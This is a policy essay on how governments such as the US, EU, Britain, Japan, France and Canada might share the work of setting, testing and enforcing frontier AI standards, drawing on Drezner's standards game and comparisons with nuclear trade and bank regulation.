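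European rules often spread because companies find it cheaper to make one product for everyone than a special version for Europe. Scholars call this the Brussels effect. The political scientist Daniel Drezner gives a broader explanation in an essay for Cato Unbound (2007), which summarises his book *All Politics Is Global*. He argues that governments that regulate large markets write the rules, and smaller countries mostly have to follow. When he wrote this, the large markets were the United States and the EU, and the success of global governance depended on whether those two agreed.

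The dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified crops shows what can happen when major powers disagree on standards. Farmers, biotechnology firms and consumer groups on each side had too much at stake in their own side's rules to accept changes. Each power promoted its own standards in the international bodies that were friendlier to it. Neither persuaded the other, and the rest of the world split between them.

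Drezner calls the burden of changing existing rules an adjustment cost, and the standards game can include it. The follower gets 2 points for sharing a standard. If B had to rewrite a major law at an adjustment cost of 3 points, following A would leave it with –1, so it would do better to keep its own standard and score 0. The EU would face such a cost if it replaced the AI Act with voluntary American rules, as would Washington if it adopted the Act's binding duties after promising developers not to.

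There is some reason for optimism, because frontier AI is young and Drezner expects coordination to be hardest in mature industries whose firms and workers can't easily move elsewhere. But changing to another set of rules will cost more each year that companies build their procedures around the current one, so the two governments would do better to agree on a test format now than in 2035.

Drezner may underestimate smaller governments when he says they can affect the process of making rules but not the outcome. France was able to weaken the nuclear suppliers' first guidelines because the other suppliers feared it would keep selling to customers they had refused. A country with a modest home market can have a lot of influence if it can supply what the others are trying to control. Mistral gives France a little of that influence over AI, though much less than its nuclear industry gave it over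 nuclear exports.

The EU has other weaknesses as a leader. It can't hold the G7 presidency. The AI Act doesn't require developers to get approval before releasing a model, and it exempts research and testing before a model's release. The summer's break-ins happened while companies were testing their agents, so the exemption may cover some of the activity that worries governments most. A developer can also withhold a model from Europe or add safeguards only there. The EU can't stop a release in the United States, as American officials can.

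### Britain as tester, Japan as author

Britain has the best claim to lead on test methods. Its AI Security Institute has a much larger budget than its American counterpart and coordinates the network of government testers. Burnham has asked the institute to develop new international standards with industry, according to Elbalad News (2026), and he wants developers to let independent experts test their most advanced models. Carney publicly welcomed the plan on 1 December and said Canada was ready to work on it with Britain and its G20 partners.

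British testers still depend on other people's goodwill, as the loss of early access to Mythos 5.1 showed. Britain could gain some independence by passing a law. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that in October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would consider making companies report serious AI incidents. Such reports would help British officials respond to harm, but they wouldn't give them access to unreleased American models.

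Chatham House thinks Britain could coordinate the middle powers while specialising in AI security. But it notes that Britain did not join the 20 countries and the EU that called in the autumn for measures to control frontier models. Norway and Finland led the statement, and the signatories included Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Britain may be saving its efforts for the G20, but it will find it harder to lead these governments in 2027 if it keeps declining to sign their statements.

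Japan has an advantage because it already has a text, the Hiroshima code, with dozens of governments behind it. An existing document is an obvious choice for everyone, and using it avoids reopening the argument over who goes first. Japan also has no frontier developer on the scale of OpenAI or Google to favour.

Governments risk settling on a standard that does very little. Cato Unbound's *Globalization and Global Governance* (2007), a response to Drezner, highlights his term "sham standards" for rules too loose and ambiguous to have a real effect. The term is a bit harsh for the Hiroshima reports, which some companies found useful internally, but the reports still lack outside checks. Japan could do more to lead by getting independent audits added to the reporting form than by recruiting another ten governments to support it.

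### Canada, France and the middle powers

Canada and France offer to convene governments, often called middle powers, that lack a large share of frontier AI and don't much want to depend on those that have one. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that none of them can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that by acting together they can keep a meaningful choice over the technology they use.

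Carney made a wider version of this argument at Davos in January 2026, when he warned middle powers to act together or "be on the menu". His AI minister, Evan Solomon, applied it to AI in October, calling for like-minded countries to build and govern the technology in coalitions. The Hindustan Times article found the response to the Davos speech patchy nine months later. Governments don't agree on who counts as a middle power, and Brazil, India and South Africa question Canada's claim to lead them. Acting together has had some successes. When Trump threatened to take Greenland, European leaders stood by Denmark and prepared trade measures, and he settled for a security agreement, though falling markets also put pressure on him.

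European governments understood the threat to Greenland in the same way, but they differ much more over AI. Some want access to the best models as soon as possible, some want the models tested first, and others are trying to build an AI industry.

According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr want countries including India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members to gain real influence by letting developers into their combined markets only after compulsory tests and independent audits. The countries would also share testing facilities and a system for reporting incidents. LaForge and Orr want them to agree on a safety agenda before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

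By jointly blocking untested models, the middle powers could penalize developers that skip testing without waiting for Washington. A developer might accept losing its customers in one of these countries, but not in all of them at once. However, the middle powers would face a prisoners' dilemma among themselves. If the others blocked an untested model, South Korea could gain by admitting it, since Korean firms would get a tool that their competitors lacked. The EU has solved this problem for its 27 members by giving them one law and one enforcer. Members of a looser coalition would at least need to promise not to admit a model while the others were examining it, much as a missile supplier consults a government that has already refused the same customer.

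Canada would also be a more credible convener if it asked more of developers at home. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026), David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the UN, explains why the country has chosen targeted laws, its own computing capacity and coalitions on particular issues over a comprehensive AI law. That approach is flexible and lets Canada work with governments that dislike regulation. But it leaves Canada without a domestic testing regime that it can ask others to copy, while France has one through the EU. France also showed with the Paris call that it can get companies to back a text that their own governments haven't signed.

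Newman (2026) argues in *The table Carney wants a seat at?* that private firms, not states, are writing the rules of the AI era. If so, it might matter little which government leads. Developers do write most of the tests and decide when to release a model. But a single letter from the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Companies make these decisions because governments have mostly chosen to let them.

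### Rotating or sharing the lead

Rotating the lead, as the G7 does with its presidency, could split the gains in the standards game. If A and B used A's form one year and B's the next, each would average 2.5 points, but companies would have to change forms every year. It would be simpler for A to write the form for test results and B the form for incidents, which would give the same average without the yearly change.

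Rotation is less suitable for enforcement. A developer that disliked one year's chair could wait for the next, and a member that opposed a project could drop it when it became chair. France will face this problem with its high-level group in January. A permanent staff would provide some continuity, as the OECD has for the Hiroshima reports, but it couldn't force a new chair to call a meeting.

Several powers could also lead together. Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* that states can cooperate without a single dominant power, and that shared rules and institutions make this easier. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* extends this argument to a "group hegemon", a few powerful countries that can together do the stabilising work none is able or willing to do alone, provided an institution shapes how they behave. The paper is about economic crises, but von der Leyen's suggestion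 at Evian that the United States and the EU lead on AI together, as they had on aviation safety, rests on the same idea.

There is evidence from finance both for and against shared leadership. Common rules for derivatives took effect without one country running the whole process, but American delay over the last Basel bank rules led other countries to delay too. Shared leadership depends on the largest members applying the rules they sign. It also lets each leader hold up the others, which is why the G7's joint statement failed in October.

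### Dividing the work

The jobs of hosting the talks, writing the tests and making companies comply can go to different countries, and the candidates' strengths differ enough to make a division sensible.

Britain is the natural host for broad talks in 2027 because it will chair the G20, which includes China. France and Canada can assemble smaller groups willing to promise more. If one of these efforts fails, the others can continue. The hosts should have no special control over the tests, so that attending a meeting in Manchester or Paris doesn't oblige a government to accept British or French methods.

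The institutes' network could write the tests, with Britain coordinating and members drafting different parts. At least two institutes should run each important test, and none should be from the developer's home country. This would address much of the complaint about conflicts of interest, including Canada's. The arrangement would need funding, because several members have little experience of running models.

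The United States and the EU would each enforce the standards under existing law. The United States can act fastest against an American developer, and the EU can fine that developer if the United States chooses not to act. Having two enforcers is therefore better than having one, even if they impose different penalties for the same failed test. Other countries could add pressure through public contracts and bank supervision. None of them could do much about a Chinese developer that stayed out of their markets, which is one reason to keep China in the broader talks.

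Bank regulation and nuclear trade already work this way, with some bodies writing the rules and others enforcing them.

When countries divide the work, a warning from one may not lead another to act. A Japanese institute might find that a model could help someone make a weapon, and American officials might still decide that the release should go ahead. The institutes could reduce this danger by publishing that they gave a serious warning, and when, without the technical details. The enforcing government could promise to answer within a fixed time. In an emergency, the developer's home government should act without waiting for the others and inform them at the same time, since a committee would be too slow.

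The United States could still refuse to let foreign institutes see unreleased models, since it would be giving up part of its head start and might fear leaks. However, the institutes can begin without its permission by testing models already on the market and agreeing on a format for the results. Giving American testers a few weeks of priority would also be acceptable in return for access to unreleased models. Washington would have more reason to agree if the joint tests had already found a danger that its own testers had missed.
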